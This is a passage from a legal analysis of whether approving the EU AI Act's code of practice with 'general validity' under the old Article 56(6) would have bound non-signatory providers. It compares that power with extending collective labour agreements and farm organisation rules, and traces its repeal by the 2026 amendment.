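However, "general" describes the code's validity, and something can be valid everywhere without being compulsory for anyone. A Spanish driving licence is valid throughout the EU, but nobody has to get one. The code's main legal function was to help providers prove that they complied with the Act. Its general validity could have meant that this proof counted across the Union.

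The form of the act is another reason to think that approval would have bound all providers. Implementing acts are binding, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains in its overview of the AI Act. The Commission could have adopted this one only after a vote by the member states, which is a heavy procedure for merely confirming that companies may use a voluntary tool.

But a binding act binds people only to what it lays down. The Commission also uses implementing decisions to publish references to harmonised standards in the Official Journal. Such a decision has legal force because it triggers the presumption of conformity, yet companies remain free to ignore the standard. An act approving the code could have worked similarly, though with a weaker benefit. Authorities would have had to accept the code as a means of proof, but providers could have used a different one.

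A more serious argument is that the words "general validity" must have added something, since lawyers usually assume that every part of a law has a purpose. The code was already a Union-level document that any provider could sign, and signatories could rely on it after the adequacy assessment. The most obvious further effect of approval would have been to extend the code to non-signatories.

Less drastic readings are possible. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to an "approved" code, so the legislature may have meant approval to be the step that made a code usable. Approval looks superfluous largely because the Commission later treated the adequacy assessment as enough to make the code usable. An approval act would also have given signatories more security than an opinion, which is not binding. The Commission could not have withdrawn the act without going back to the committee of member states,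 and national courts would have had to respect it unless the Court of Justice declared it invalid.

The phrase "general validity" can be explained without assuming that it was meant to bind non-signatories. The approval power also covered codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content, because Article 50(7) of the Act referred to the procedure in Article 56(6). National market surveillance authorities check compliance with those labelling duties, whereas the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A binding act that made every national authority accept the same labelling code would clearly have been useful. The legislature may also simply have copied the phrase from the GDPR, where general validity matters for data transfers, without deciding what effect it should have in the AI Act.

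Kutterer and Karathanasis also argue that general validity could have removed a competitive advantage of not signing. Signatories take on detailed commitments, and the Commission checks whether they keep them. A rival may stay out because it expects the regulator to start with signatories that fall short. General validity would also have made Article 56 more consistent, they argue, because the common rules that the Commission could adopt if a code failed would likewise apply to all providers. Recital 117 of the Act gives this argument some support, since it presents approval and common rules as alternatives.

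The problem they describe was real, but the Act dealt with it in other ways. Non-signatories still had to comply with Articles 53 and 55 and prove it by other adequate means. Kutterer and Karathanasis themselves note that the Commission can take commitments under a code into account when setting fines, which gives providers a reason to sign. Consistency does not require the two powers to have the same effect just because they are alternatives. Common rules would have replaced a missing or inadequate code, while approval would have endorsed a good one. The need to bind every provider is more obvious in the first case.

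### The case against it

Recital 117 is the clearest statement that providers could decline a code. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it says they should be able to use other adequate means if codes or standards are unavailable, "or they choose not to rely on those". The recital mentions approval and general validity two sentences earlier, so the drafters had approved codes in mind when they wrote that providers could choose.

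A supporter of the binding reading could reply that recitals are not binding and that this one refers to codes in general, not specifically to a code with general validity. The first point would matter more if the recital contradicted an article, but here the recital helps to interpret a phrase that the articles leave undefined, which is an ordinary use of a recital.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) carry more weight because they are operative provisions. Under both, a provider that does not "adhere to an approved code of practice" or comply with a harmonised standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. The legislature evidently expected that the Commission might approve a code and some providers would lawfully stay outside it. Article 56(6) combined approval and general validity in one act, so an approved code would also have been generally valid. If general validity had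 bound every provider to the code, the alternative route would have been useless as soon as the Commission approved the code.

The best reply is that "approved" in Articles 53 and 55 may mean only "found adequate", as the Commission's practice suggests. The two articles would then describe the position after an adequacy assessment, not after the further step of an approval act. This is possible, but it would give "approved" in those articles a different meaning from "approve" in Article 56. It would also only remove an obstacle to the binding reading. Neither article contains an exception that would have closed the alternative route when a code gained general validity.

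Article 56(7), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, lets the AI Office "invite" providers to adhere to a code. Gasiola cites this power as evidence that adherence would have stayed voluntary after approval. It is weaker evidence, because the AI Office could have sent its invitations before the Commission approved a code, and because a public authority can make a text binding on companies without making them signatories. German labour law, on which Kutterer and Karathanasis rely, allows this for employers.

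The legislature used a different expression, "common rules", when it gave the Commission power to regulate the whole field in Article 56(9). If it had wanted approval to produce common rules as well, it could have used the same words. The conditions attached to the two powers also suggest that they differed in reach, even though both involved an implementing act and the same committee procedure. The Commission could write common rules only if a code was late or inadequate, but approval had no such condition. If approval had bound providers that did not sign, the Commission could have imposed 40 measures written by outside experts more easily than rules of its own.

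The provisions on fines create a further difficulty. Kutterer and Karathanasis list the grounds on which the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model: infringing the Act, failing to comply with a request for information, disregarding measures the Commission has ordered, and denying access for an evaluation. Breaking a code of practice is not among them. To fine a non-signatory for ignoring a measure in the code, the Commission would have had to argue that the measure only spelled out what Article 53 or 55 already required, which would have been hard to show for many measures. The EU treaties contain a similar limit.

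### What an implementing act may do

Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the Commission to adopt implementing acts where a law needs uniform conditions for its application. Article 290 covers delegated acts, through which the Commission can supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council can each veto a delegated act, but not an implementing act. If the Commission could add new duties by implementing act, it could avoid their veto.

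Under the AI Act, the Commission needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, because that changes the law itself. Article 56(6) provided only for an implementing act.

Two 2014 judgments explain the difference. In Case C-427/12, the Commission challenged a law on biocides (products such as disinfectants and insect repellents) that let it set certain fees by implementing act, arguing that this called for a delegated act. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge. It held that implementing acts are meant to give further detail to the content of a law so that the law applies uniformly, and that the legislature has some discretion in choosing between the two instruments.

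In Case C-65/13, the Parliament challenged rules that the Commission had made for EURES, a network through which national employment services share vacancies. The Court said that an implementing measure must respect the essential general aims of the law it implements, and must be necessary or appropriate to carry it out without supplementing or amending it. The Parliament lost because the Court found that the Commission's rules only gave further detail.

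Both challenges failed, so the limit leaves the Commission considerable discretion. An implementing act can be much more detailed than the law it implements, but it cannot impose a duty that the law does not contain.

How this limit affected an approval act would have depended on what general validity meant. A measure that went beyond the Act would have created no new duty on the reliance reading, since a provider could have declined the code and proved compliance in another way. On the binding reading, every measure would have had to specify a duty in Article 53 or 55. The Court prefers, where possible, to interpret EU legislation compatibly with the treaties. That favours the reliance reading, because the Commission could then have approved the whole code with much less risk of exceeding its powers.

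Martin Ebers, writing on Verfassungsblog about the third draft, accepted that providers could in theory prove compliance in other ways, but expected even a voluntary code to shape how the Commission interpreted and enforced the Act. Approving excessive measures would then have put companies under pressure that Parliament and the Council had never agreed to. This is a reasonable objection to approving such a code, but not an argument that approval would have bound non-signatories. The European Commission also denies that the final code adds any duties.

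### External evaluators as a test case

The code's provision on external evaluators shows how hard it can be to tell whether the code details an existing duty or adds a new one. Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to evaluate a model with systemic risk using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The article doesn't specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

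Ebers objected to the third draft's mandatory external assessments. The final Safety and Security chapter still provides for external evaluators, and Gasiola describes this provision as controversial. The provision allows exceptions, for example when a signatory has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator.

If the Commission had approved the code and the binding reading were correct, it could have defended a duty to use external evaluators as a specification of "state of the art". A company has an interest in finding its own model safe, and outsiders may notice dangers that its staff miss. If good evaluation practice already includes outside testing, an implementing act that requires it only describes how to perform an existing duty properly.

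The company would have had a stronger case. Recital 114 mentions internal testing as an option, and a general duty to use outside testers would have removed it. The duty would also have made the model's release depend on someone other than the provider, affecting cost, timing and confidentiality. Elsewhere in the Act, the legislature expressly required an outside body to assess certain high-risk AI systems, so the lack of a similar requirement in Article 55 looks deliberate. The duty would have met the Court's first condition, since it serves the Act's safety aims, but it would probably have failed the second by supplementing the law.

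The words "as appropriate" in the recital make this less certain. An implementing act could have identified when internal testing alone was not enough, such as for a new model with unusually dangerous capabilities. That would have been closer to specification, and the exceptions in the final code already partly do this. A deadline in days for reporting serious incidents would have been easier to defend, because it would make the Article 55 duty to report them "without undue delay" more precise.

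The Copyright chapter raises a similar question. A draft measure asked providers to reduce the risk that other companies' AI systems, built on their models, would repeatedly produce infringing material. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, but Ebers argued that neither the AI Act nor the EU's copyright directive made model providers responsible for downstream infringements. The final chapter still asks signatories for technical safeguards against infringing output. If general validity had made that measure binding on all providers, it would have been open to the same challenge.

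### How a non-signatory could have gone to court

Under Article 263 TFEU, a non-signatory could have asked the General Court, the EU court that hears most cases brought by companies, to annul an approval act. It would have had two months from the act's publication to file, plus a few extra days under the court's rules. The company could have argued that the Commission had exceeded its implementing power or had broken the procedure for adopting the act. Bringing the case would not have suspended the act, so the company would have had to request suspension separately and show urgency.

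The difficulty would have been standing, the right to bring the case. A company can always challenge a decision addressed to it, but an approval act would have had no specific addressee. A company challenging a general act must usually show that the act affects it individually. Under the Court's test, from the 1963 *Plaumann* case, the company must be distinguishable from everyone else almost as if the act were addressed to it. Declining to sign would hardly have been enough, because any future provider could do the same.

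Since 2009 the treaty has offered companies an easier route against general acts that are not legislation. The act must directly affect the company's legal position, and it must not need any further implementing measures. The company's standing would then have depended on what general validity meant:

| Reading | Effect of approval on the non-signatory | Likely standing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | None on its legal duties | No |
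| Yardstick | The Commission would still have had to assess its methods | Doubtful |
| Binding | New duties without any further decision | Yes |

The court might therefore have had to decide what general validity meant before deciding whether to hear the case. The Commission could have argued in its defence that approval did not affect non-signatories. If the court had dismissed the case for that reason, the company would have lost but obtained a judgment confirming that it did not have to follow the code.

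A non-signatory could have contested the code indirectly, in a national court. National courts cannot declare an EU act invalid, but if they have serious doubts about its validity, they must refer the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267 TFEU. Such cases usually start with a challenge to a national regulator's decision, but the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. A non-signatory would therefore probably have needed a private dispute, such as a lawsuit by a competitor or rightsholder over its failure to follow the approved code. It could then have argued that the code did not bind it or that the approval act was invalid.

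This route would not have been a safe substitute for a direct challenge. Under the Court's case law, a company that clearly could have brought an action for annulment but let the deadline pass cannot later attack the same act through a national court. If general validity had bound non-signatories, one with a model already on the EU market might well have been barred in this way. A company that entered the market years later would have had a better excuse for missing the deadline.

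A provider could also have waited until the Commission fined it. As the addressee of the fine, it would have had standing to challenge it, and Article 277 TFEU would have let it argue that the approval act behind the fine was unlawful. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now sets out the procedure and safeguards that apply before such a fine. But waiting would have meant ignoring the code and risking a penalty of up to 3% of global turnover. It would also have been slow, because if the Commission had approved the code in the autumn of 2025, it would not have had the power to fine providers for most of a year.

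## Comparison with the extension of collective labour agreements

Many European countries let a public authority extend a collective labour agreement to employers that never accepted it. Kutterer and Karathanasis relied on this practice when they argued that approval under Article 56(6) could have bound every provider. The comparison mostly weakens their argument, because laws that bind outsiders usually state that effect openly and attach conditions to it, such as a request from the parties, proof that those parties represent their field, or a public interest test. Article 56(6) neither stated such an effect nor attached such conditions. The comparison is more balanced as a matter of policy, because some of the reasons for extending a wage agreement also apply to AI companies.

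### Germany's declaration of general binding force

A German collective agreement on pay normally covers only members of the union and employers that belong to the employers' association or signed the agreement themselves. Agreements can also regulate holidays and notice periods, and even canteens and smoking bans, according to the law firm Buse's *Collective bargaining and strikes*. Section 5 of the Collective Agreements Act (Tarifvertragsgesetz) lets the state extend an agreement to everyone else in its field through a declaration of general binding force. The text of the section, in Haufe's *Tarifvertragsgesetz § 5 Allgemeinverbindlichkeit*, lays down these steps:

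1. **Application.** The union and the employers' side apply together. Neither can apply alone.
2. **Hearing.** The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs must let the employers and workers whom the declaration would affect comment in writing and speak at a public hearing. Interested unions, employers' associations and the labour ministries of the federal states concerned have the same right.
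3. **Committee.** The ministry needs the agreement of a committee with three members from the national employers' organisations and three from the unions.
4. **Decision.** The ministry may make the declaration if it appears necessary in the public interest. If one of the federal states concerned objects, the ministry also needs the federal government's consent.
5. **Publication.** The ministry publishes the declaration together with the terms that it makes binding.

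The labour lawyer Däubler (2012) points out that either side can block an extension in the committee, since three votes against are enough to prevent a resolution. This gives an outside employer some indirect protection, because representatives of employers in general must agree before the state binds that employer.

Under Section 5, an extension is normally in the public interest if the agreement has become the predominant influence on working conditions in its field, or if the state must step in to protect the effectiveness of collective agreements from harmful economic developments. When Däubler wrote, the law also required that the employers already covered by an agreement employ at least half of the workers in its field. The legislature relaxed the conditions in 2014 in response to a long decline in collective bargaining. The share of employees whose employer follows a collective agreement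 fell from 79% in 1996 to 49% in 2024, according to the labour ministry's *Nationaler Aktionsplan zur Förderung von Tarifverhandlungen in Deutschland* (BMAS, 2026). So the lack of a numerical threshold in Article 56(6) proves little by itself. German law no longer has one either, but it requires a joint application, a hearing and a public-interest test.

German courts also enforce the formal requirements for extension. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 2016 that a declaration is invalid if the ministry's leadership did not deal with it. The Niedersächsisches Sozialministerium's *Verzeichnis der allgemeinverbindlichen Tarifverträge in Niedersachsen* (2026), a register of extended agreements in Lower Saxony, still marks the older declarations that have this defect.

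Few collective agreements in Germany are extended, but the authorities grant most applications. Germany had 225 generally binding agreements on 1 January 2026, about one in 400 of all agreements in force, according to figures the government gave parliament in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklung der Allgemeinverbindlicherklärung von Tarifverträgen in Deutschland* (2026). Between 2019 and 2025 the authorities received 199 applications under section 5. They granted 184 and refused nine, and the applicants withdrew five. More than a third of the applications came from the security industry. All nine refusals came from federal states, to which the ministry can delegate the decision, and Saxony refused three agreements for security guards. An application reaches the authorities only if both sides of the industry want it, which helps explain the high success rate.

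### An employer that pays €14

Suppose a union and an association of hotel companies agree on a wage of €16 an hour. A company outside the association pays €14. This is legal if no higher minimum wage applies to its industry, because the general statutory minimum for 2026 is €13.90. Its workers cannot claim €16, even if they belong to the union, because the agreement does not cover their employer.

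The ministry then declares the agreement generally binding. From the date the declaration takes effect, the agreement's terms also apply to the company and its workers, without any change to their employment contracts. Someone who works 160 hours a month can claim another €320 a month, so a company with 50 such workers owes another €16,000 a month. A worker who still receives €14 can sue for the difference in a labour court. If the company had been paying €17, its workers would keep the higher wage, because German law allows a contract to depart from a collective agreement in the worker's favour.

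The company cannot avoid the €16 by showing that its workers are content or that it gives them longer holidays. A different collective agreement might free it from the €16 in some cases. Section 5 requires an employer to follow an extended agreement on a joint fund, such as one for holiday pay, even if another agreement covers that employer, but it has no such rule for ordinary wage agreements. The binding effect ends when the agreement expires, or earlier if the ministry revokes the declaration.

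Under the binding reading of Article 56(6), a non-signatory would have been in much the same position as the employer paying €14. Under the reliance reading, the non-signatory could have defended its own method before the Commission, an option the employer does not have.

### Agreements between employers and unions at EU level

The EU has its own procedure for agreements between employers' organisations and unions. Under Article 155 TFEU, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2021), the two sides can carry out an EU-level agreement through their own and the member states' usual practices or, on certain subjects of social policy, jointly request a Council decision. The Council acts on a proposal from the Commission, and the European Parliament only has a right to be informed.

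The Council has done this through directives, which oblige member states to bring their national law into line. One of the first concerned parental leave. Two employers' organisations, UNICE and CEEP, and the European Trade Union Confederation concluded the underlying agreement in December 1995, and the directive followed in June 1996. UEAPME, an association of craft businesses and small and medium-sized companies, had not taken part in the negotiations. It asked the EU courts to annul the directive or at least to exempt small companies, as Eurofound's *ECJ rejects UEAPME's case against the parental leave Directive* (1998) recounts.

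The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, dismissed the case (T-135/96) as inadmissible, but it set out conditions for later agreements. No organisation has a general right to join the negotiations. However, the Court held that, because the Parliament does not take part in this kind of lawmaking, the principle of democracy requires the people to participate instead through the organisations that conclude the agreement. The Commission and the Council must check that the signatories, taken together, are sufficiently representative in relation to the agreement's content. If they are not, the two institutions must refuse to give the agreement effect. An excluded organisation can challenge the directive in court if its participation was needed to make the signatories sufficiently representative.

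UEAPME did not meet this test. It said it represented more small companies than UNICE, but that was not enough, because UNICE also had small companies among its members and a mandate to speak for private businesses of every size. Thompsons' *EU social dialogue the court weighs in*, a note by a law firm that works for trade unions, observes that the check gives the Commission and the Council influence over the negotiations themselves. The parties know that their agreement may fail if they leave out an important organisation.

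The Court's reasoning creates a difficulty for the binding reading of Article 56(6). On that reading, an approval act could have turned the code's measures into rules for every provider without a vote by the Parliament or any required check of whom the code's drafters or signatories represented. A defender of the reading could reply that implementing acts never need the Parliament's vote, which is a good answer for measures that only specify Articles 53 and 55, but not for a measure that adds a duty.

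The second leading case, C-928/19 P, concerned the Commission's freedom to refuse to propose implementing an agreement. In December 2015 a union delegation and an employers' organisation for central government signed an agreement on informing and consulting civil servants. In February 2016 they asked the Commission for a proposal to implement it. The Commission refused two years later because governments are responsible for organising their own administrations, many countries already had similar rules, and the effect would vary with how centralised each country was. The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) sued. It argued that the Commission could refuse only if the signatories were unrepresentative or the agreement unlawful, since Article 155 provides that such agreements "shall be implemented".

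The Court of Justice ruled against EPSU in 2021, holding that those words mean only that an agreement must follow one of the two routes in the article. The Commission decides whether a proposal would serve the general interest of the Union, because otherwise the interests of the signatories alone would prevail. According to the Court's press release, *Appeal by EPSU* (2021), judges review that decision only to a limited extent because it involves political, economic and social choices. In their commentary on the judgment, *Social Europe without Social Dialogue*, Carré and Steiert expect agreements between employers and unions to play only a limited role in EU social policy from now on.

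Article 56(6) gave the Commission at least as much discretion, so a signatory that wanted its competitors to face the same measures probably could not have forced the Commission to act.

### Farm organisations' rules

Article 164 of Regulation (EU) No 1308/2013, the EU's main law on agricultural markets, is the closest parallel in business regulation. It covers producer organisations, which farmers form to sell their crops together, for example, and interbranch organisations, which bring farmers together with processors or traders. If a recognised organisation is representative of its area and requests it, the member state may make some of the organisation's rules binding on non-member businesses there.

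The regulation sets numerical thresholds for representativeness. A producer organisation for fruit and vegetables must account for at least 60% of the volume of production or trade in the area, and in other cases the minimum is two thirds. A producer organisation must also include more than half of the producers concerned, so that a few large farms cannot impose their rules on everyone else.

In an area where 400 growers produce 100,000 tonnes of apples a year, an organisation with 190 of these growers and 62,000 tonnes would pass the volume test but fail the membership test. It would need at least 201 growers before the state could extend its rules.

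The rules must also pursue an aim listed in Article 164, such as market reporting, environmental protection, research or stricter production standards, and must not harm other businesses or fix prices. Extensions are temporary. For fruit and vegetables, *Producer Organisations* (2018) normally requires rules to have been in force for at least a year before they are extended, and allows them to bind outsiders for no more than three years. *Regulation (EU) No 1379/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) creates a similar system for fisheries. An organisation of fish farmers needs to account for only 40% of the quantities marketed in the area, but the extension lasts between 60 days and 12 months.

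These laws are also worded differently from Article 56(6). The fisheries regulation allows a member state to make an organisation's agreements binding on "other operators who do not belong to that organisation". The EU legislature evidently knew how to write a rule that binds outsiders, but it used no such words in the AI Act.

### The four powers side by side

| | German declaration | Article 155 TFEU | Article 164, farm rules | Old Article 56(6), AI Act |
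|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties to the text | A union and employers | EU-level unions and employers' organisations | Members of a farm organisation | None; independent experts wrote the code and providers could sign it afterwards |
| Who asks | Both parties together | The signatories together | The organisation | Nobody had to |
| Representativeness | No fixed threshold since 2014, but a predominant agreement normally qualifies | The signatories together must be sufficiently representative | 60% or two thirds of volume; for producer organisations, also over half of producers | No requirement |
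| Public-interest test | Yes | The Commission judges the Union's general interest | No general test, but a list of permitted aims and a ban on harming others | None in the article |
| Effect on outsiders | The agreement's terms apply to them | National law applies the terms to them | The extended rules bind them | "General validity", without a definition |
| Way out | None, except perhaps through another collective agreement | None for employers within scope | None for businesses within scope | Alternative adequate means, unless the binding reading was right |
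| Duration | Until the agreement ends or the ministry revokes the declaration | Until the EU changes the law | A limited period | No limit stated |
| Enforcement | Mainly workers' claims in labour courts | National authorities and courts | National authorities | The Commission, but with no fine for breaching the code as such |

The biggest difference, shown in the first row, is that providers did not bargain over the AI code as unions and employers bargain over wages. In the wage agreement, the union wants more than €16, the employers want to pay less, and each side can refuse to sign. The result is therefore some evidence that a company in that industry can tolerate the terms. Providers could comment on drafts of the code, but the independent experts decided the final text. A provider that disliked a measure could decline to sign but could not hold out for a better one.

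The 21 full signatures provide some of the missing evidence, since companies would not commit to measures they considered unworkable. But the code is voluntary, and signatories can withdraw at any time. A company may accept a demanding measure on those terms and still oppose it as a permanent legal duty. The signatures therefore cannot replace the consent that employers give when they conclude a wage agreement and apply for its extension.

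It would also have been hard to measure whether the signatories were representative. In farm law, the measure can be tonnes produced. For AI models, one could count providers, users, revenue or computing power, and the results would differ widely. The signatories probably account for most of the use of general-purpose AI models in Europe, but they may be a minority of providers, because any company with a sufficiently general model can qualify as one, however few customers it has. Under a test like the one for apple growers, they might have met the requirement on volume but not the one on membership.

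### The German, French and Dutch wording

All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, and courts compare them when a phrase is unclear. German, French and Dutch each have an established term for extending a collective agreement. The EU's Posted Workers Directive of 1996 guarantees certain local working conditions to workers whose employer sends them to another member state. Its English version calls extended agreements "universally applicable".

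| | Old Article 56(6) | National term for labour extension | Posted Workers Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | *allgemeine Gültigkeit* | *Allgemeinverbindlicherklärung* | *für allgemein verbindlich erklärt* |
| French | *validité générale* | *extension* | *d'application générale* |
| Dutch | *algemene geldigheid* | *algemeenverbindendverklaring* | *algemeen verbindend verklaard* |

The German and Dutch terms for extending a collective labour agreement contain the word for "binding" (*verbindlich*, *verbindend*), while the AI Act uses the word for "validity" (*Gültigkeit*, *geldigheid*) in those languages. The French version of the Act also uses neither of the French terms for such an extension. This weakens the comparison with German labour law that Kutterer and Karathanasis rely on, because a German lawyer who wanted to give the Commission the same power would have had an obvious word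 for it.

The difference doesn't settle the question, however. Although "valid" and "binding" mean different things, a valid legal rule usually binds the people it applies to. The translators also had to follow an English text, and *allgemeine Gültigkeit* is the natural translation of "general validity", whatever the drafters meant by it.

The French version of the GDPR describes codes of conduct with general validity as *d'application générale*, the term that the Posted Workers Directive uses for extended labour agreements. Yet companies apparently remain free not to join a GDPR code. If the term can appear without the effect of labour extension, its absence from the AI Act is only modest evidence against that effect. The language versions make it unlikely that the legislature consciously copied labour extension, but it may still have wanted a similar effect and described it badly.

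### Undercutting and free-riding

The usual argument for extension is that employers outside an agreement should not win business by paying less. The members of the German parliament who requested the government's figures described extension as a way to curb competition over wage costs. The purposes of Norway's extension law, *The General Application Act* (1993), include preventing distorted competition and ensuring equal treatment for foreign workers. Some employers agree. In BMAS's consultation for the action plan, the hairdressers' regional associations offered their trade as a test case for changes to the extension procedure.

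AI providers can undercut each other too. Suppose two companies finish similar models in the same month. One has signed the code and spends six weeks on external evaluation. The other tests only in-house, releases its model first and wins the customers. If this happens often enough, signatories will regret signing, and some may withdraw.

The two outsiders, however, are in different legal positions. The employer that pays €14 obeys the law, and without an extension nothing obliges it to pay more. A non-signatory that saves money by testing badly already breaks Article 55, and the Commission can act against it without making the code binding. The argument for extension is therefore weaker for the code, provided that the Commission enforces the Act. If the Commission rarely checked non-signatories, staying outside the code would give them a commercial advantage, but the obvious remedy would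 be to check them more often.

Supporters of extension also object to free-riding, in which outsiders benefit from an arrangement without sharing its cost. A fund in Germany's construction industry collects contributions from employers and pays for benefits such as holiday pay. The Bundesanzeiger, Germany's official gazette, published a declaration extending the fund's rules, with some restrictions, from 1 July 2025. If outside companies paid nothing, they could offer lower prices, and the fund would depend on a shrinking group of members. EU farm law addresses free-riding more directly. Article 165 of Regulation 1308/2013 lets a member state require non-members that benefit from an organisation's extended activities to pay part of the cost.

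Signatories of the AI code may create similar benefits for others. Their work on testing methods can help the whole industry, and a record of responsible behaviour may reduce the demand for stricter laws. But anyone can read the code free of charge, and it has no common fund that outsiders could deplete. Most of the benefits come from work that the signatories also do for their own reasons. If free-riding did become a problem, non-signatories could share the cost of particular joint projects, such as developing better safety tests, as in the farm model. This would be a narrower solution than imposing all 40 measures on them.

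### The objections to binding outsiders

The most basic objection is that extension binds those who did not consent. The German employers' confederation (BDA) argues that freedom of association includes a right to stay out of an association. It also regards extension as an exception to the normal system of collective bargaining, as the title of its paper *The declaration of general applicability of collective agreements is an exceptional instrument* indicates. A company that chose not to sign the code could similarly argue that the code should not govern its business.

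Defenders of extension can reply that laws often bind people who disagree with them. An extended agreement doesn't make the outside employer a member of the association, and it binds only because a public authority has decided that it should. This reply is convincing in Germany, where the outsider can speak at a hearing, the employers' organisations can block the committee and the ministry has to consider the public interest. Under Article 56(6), non-signatories would have had only the vote of the member states and uncertain access to the courts. The consent objection is therefore considerably stronger against a binding code than against an extended collective agreement.

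Extension can also keep new companies out of a market. The cost of a €16 wage rises with the size of the workforce, so the outside employer in the example would pay an extra €1,600 a month with five workers and €160,000 with 500. But many of the code's measures cost about the same whatever the provider's size. A thorough external evaluation of a model costs nearly as much when the model has few customers, and a young company has less revenue to pay for it.

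This objection is stronger for some chapters of the code than for others. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, and a company that can spend tens of millions of euros on a training run can probably afford to have the result tested. The Transparency chapter consists largely of documentation that the Act already requires. The Copyright chapter is harder to defend against the objection, because it can apply to small providers and requires technical work on their web crawlers and models. German declarations can exclude part of an agreement's field, as the restrictions in the construction case show. Article 56(6) did not mention exemptions, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have protected small providers in the same way.

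A related worry is that established companies use extension against their rivals. They agree on standards that they already meet, and the state then imposes the cost of meeting them on everyone else. This was part of UEAPME's complaint about the parental leave agreement, which it believed larger companies had negotiated on behalf of small ones. The membership test in farm law exists because of the same worry.

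Independent experts wrote the AI code, so its signatories had less control over the text than the parties to a wage agreement have. They still had some influence through the providers' separate workshops with the drafters, and large companies have more staff to send to such meetings than small ones. However, the best-known non-signatory, Meta, is an established company that does not need protection from bigger competitors. The danger would have been greater for future providers, which did not yet exist and so could not comment on the drafts.

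Finally, the prospect of extension can make people less willing to negotiate. Workers have less reason to join a union if they will receive the agreed wage anyway, and employers may resist generous terms that could later cover a whole industry. In Germany the joint application requirement limits the second problem, since the state cannot extend an ordinary agreement under section 5 unless the employers who concluded it join in applying. Employers may even offer more if they know their competitors will have to pay the same.

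Article 56(6) gave providers no such control. If they had believed that approval would bind the whole industry, those with doubts would have had good reason to press for a weaker text, and perhaps to refuse to sign so that the code looked less widely accepted. The drafters might then have produced a code that more companies could tolerate but that did less for safety. But the Commission's power to impose common rules if the code failed would have encouraged providers to accept some code, though not necessarily a demanding one, because a provider that helped cause that failure risked getting rules over which it had even less influence.

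## What the 2026 amendment removed and what it left

The 2026 amendment ended the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity. It kept the Commission's separate power to adopt common rules for all providers if a code proves inadequate. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justified the repeal by saying that codes have limited legal effect. This is consistent with the view that approval would not have bound providers that hadn't signed the code, but it is only modest evidence of what the 2024 text meant. The amendment also left the word "approved" in three articles, although the Commission can no longer approve a code in the old sense.

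### From the proposal to the repeal

The European Commission itself proposed the repeal in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 19 November 2025. The proposal was part of a package intended to make EU digital law cheaper to comply with. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that the proposal would remove its powers to give codes of practice "general validity in the Union", but did not explain what that status would have meant. It described the amendments as technical and did not prepare an impact assessment.

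In the proposed recital 23, the Commission justified removing three powers on the single ground that it should set harmonised conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. Two were powers to approve codes, one for general-purpose AI models under Article 56(6) and the other for marking and labelling AI-generated content under Article 50(7). The third, in Article 72(3), concerned a template for the plans that providers of high-risk AI systems use to monitor their products once they are on the market. The Commission described a specific benefit, more flexibility for providers, only for removing the template power.

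The proposal also contained a drafting error. The old Article 56(6) had two subparagraphs, one on the adequacy assessment and one on approval, and the Commission proposed to replace only "the first subparagraph". Taken literally, this would have rewritten the assessment and left the approval power in force. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, corrected the instruction to cover the whole paragraph.

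At least one government, France, wanted to keep the powers. The Council's presidency asked for written comments by 26 February, and 21 member states replied. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), France asked the presidency to delete recital 23. It argued that implementing acts involve member states directly in decisions "for which they bear most of the operational and budgetary consequences". It also saw keeping the powers as compatible with simplification. France wrote that involving governments early reduces the risk of divergent interpretations, practical difficulties and later revisions.

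France's comment covered the three powers together, but its arguments apply to some better than others. National authorities supervise most high-risk AI systems, so they would have had to work with the monitoring template. The Commission alone enforces Articles 53 and 55, so a code for general-purpose AI models has few operational consequences for member states and creates little risk of divergent interpretations. A better argument for keeping the vote on this code, which France did not make, is that governments have an interest in the safety of models used in their countries, whoever enforces the law.

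The repeal remained. In a later text, document 6963/26, the Council of the EU justified it further by saying that codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. The Council may have been responding to objections such as France's.

| Text | Part of Article 56(6) to replace | Reason for removing the approval power |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | First subparagraph | Approval is not strictly necessary |
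| Second Presidency compromise, February 2026 | Whole paragraph | The same |
| Later Council text, 6963/26 | Whole paragraph | The same, because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity |
| Final regulation, July 2026 | Whole paragraph | As in the later Council text |

The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The new Article 56(6) is identical to the one the Commission proposed in November.

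Article 1(21) of the published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removes the power to approve a code. It replaces all of paragraph 6 with text on monitoring codes, assessing their adequacy and publishing that assessment. Article 1(20) removes the matching power for labelling codes. The phrase "general validity" remains in recital 117 of the 2024 Act because the amendment did not change the old preamble, but no article now supports it.

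### The argument in recital 41

The proposed recital 23 became recital 41 of the final regulation. In it, the European Parliament and Council of the EU argue as follows:

1. The Commission should adopt harmonised conditions for carrying out a rule only where this is strictly necessary.
2. Codes of practice have limited legal effect and, in particular, grant no presumption of conformity.
3. It is therefore not strictly necessary for the Commission to approve them by implementing act.
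4. Providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The first step is a political choice. France's objection concerned this step, since a government may want a vote even where the Commission could manage without one. Recital 41 contains no answer to that objection.

The statement about the presumption of conformity is correct, since Article 53(4) reserves it for harmonised standards. "Limited legal effect" also fairly describes a code that the Commission has assessed but not approved, even if the code matters a lot in practice.

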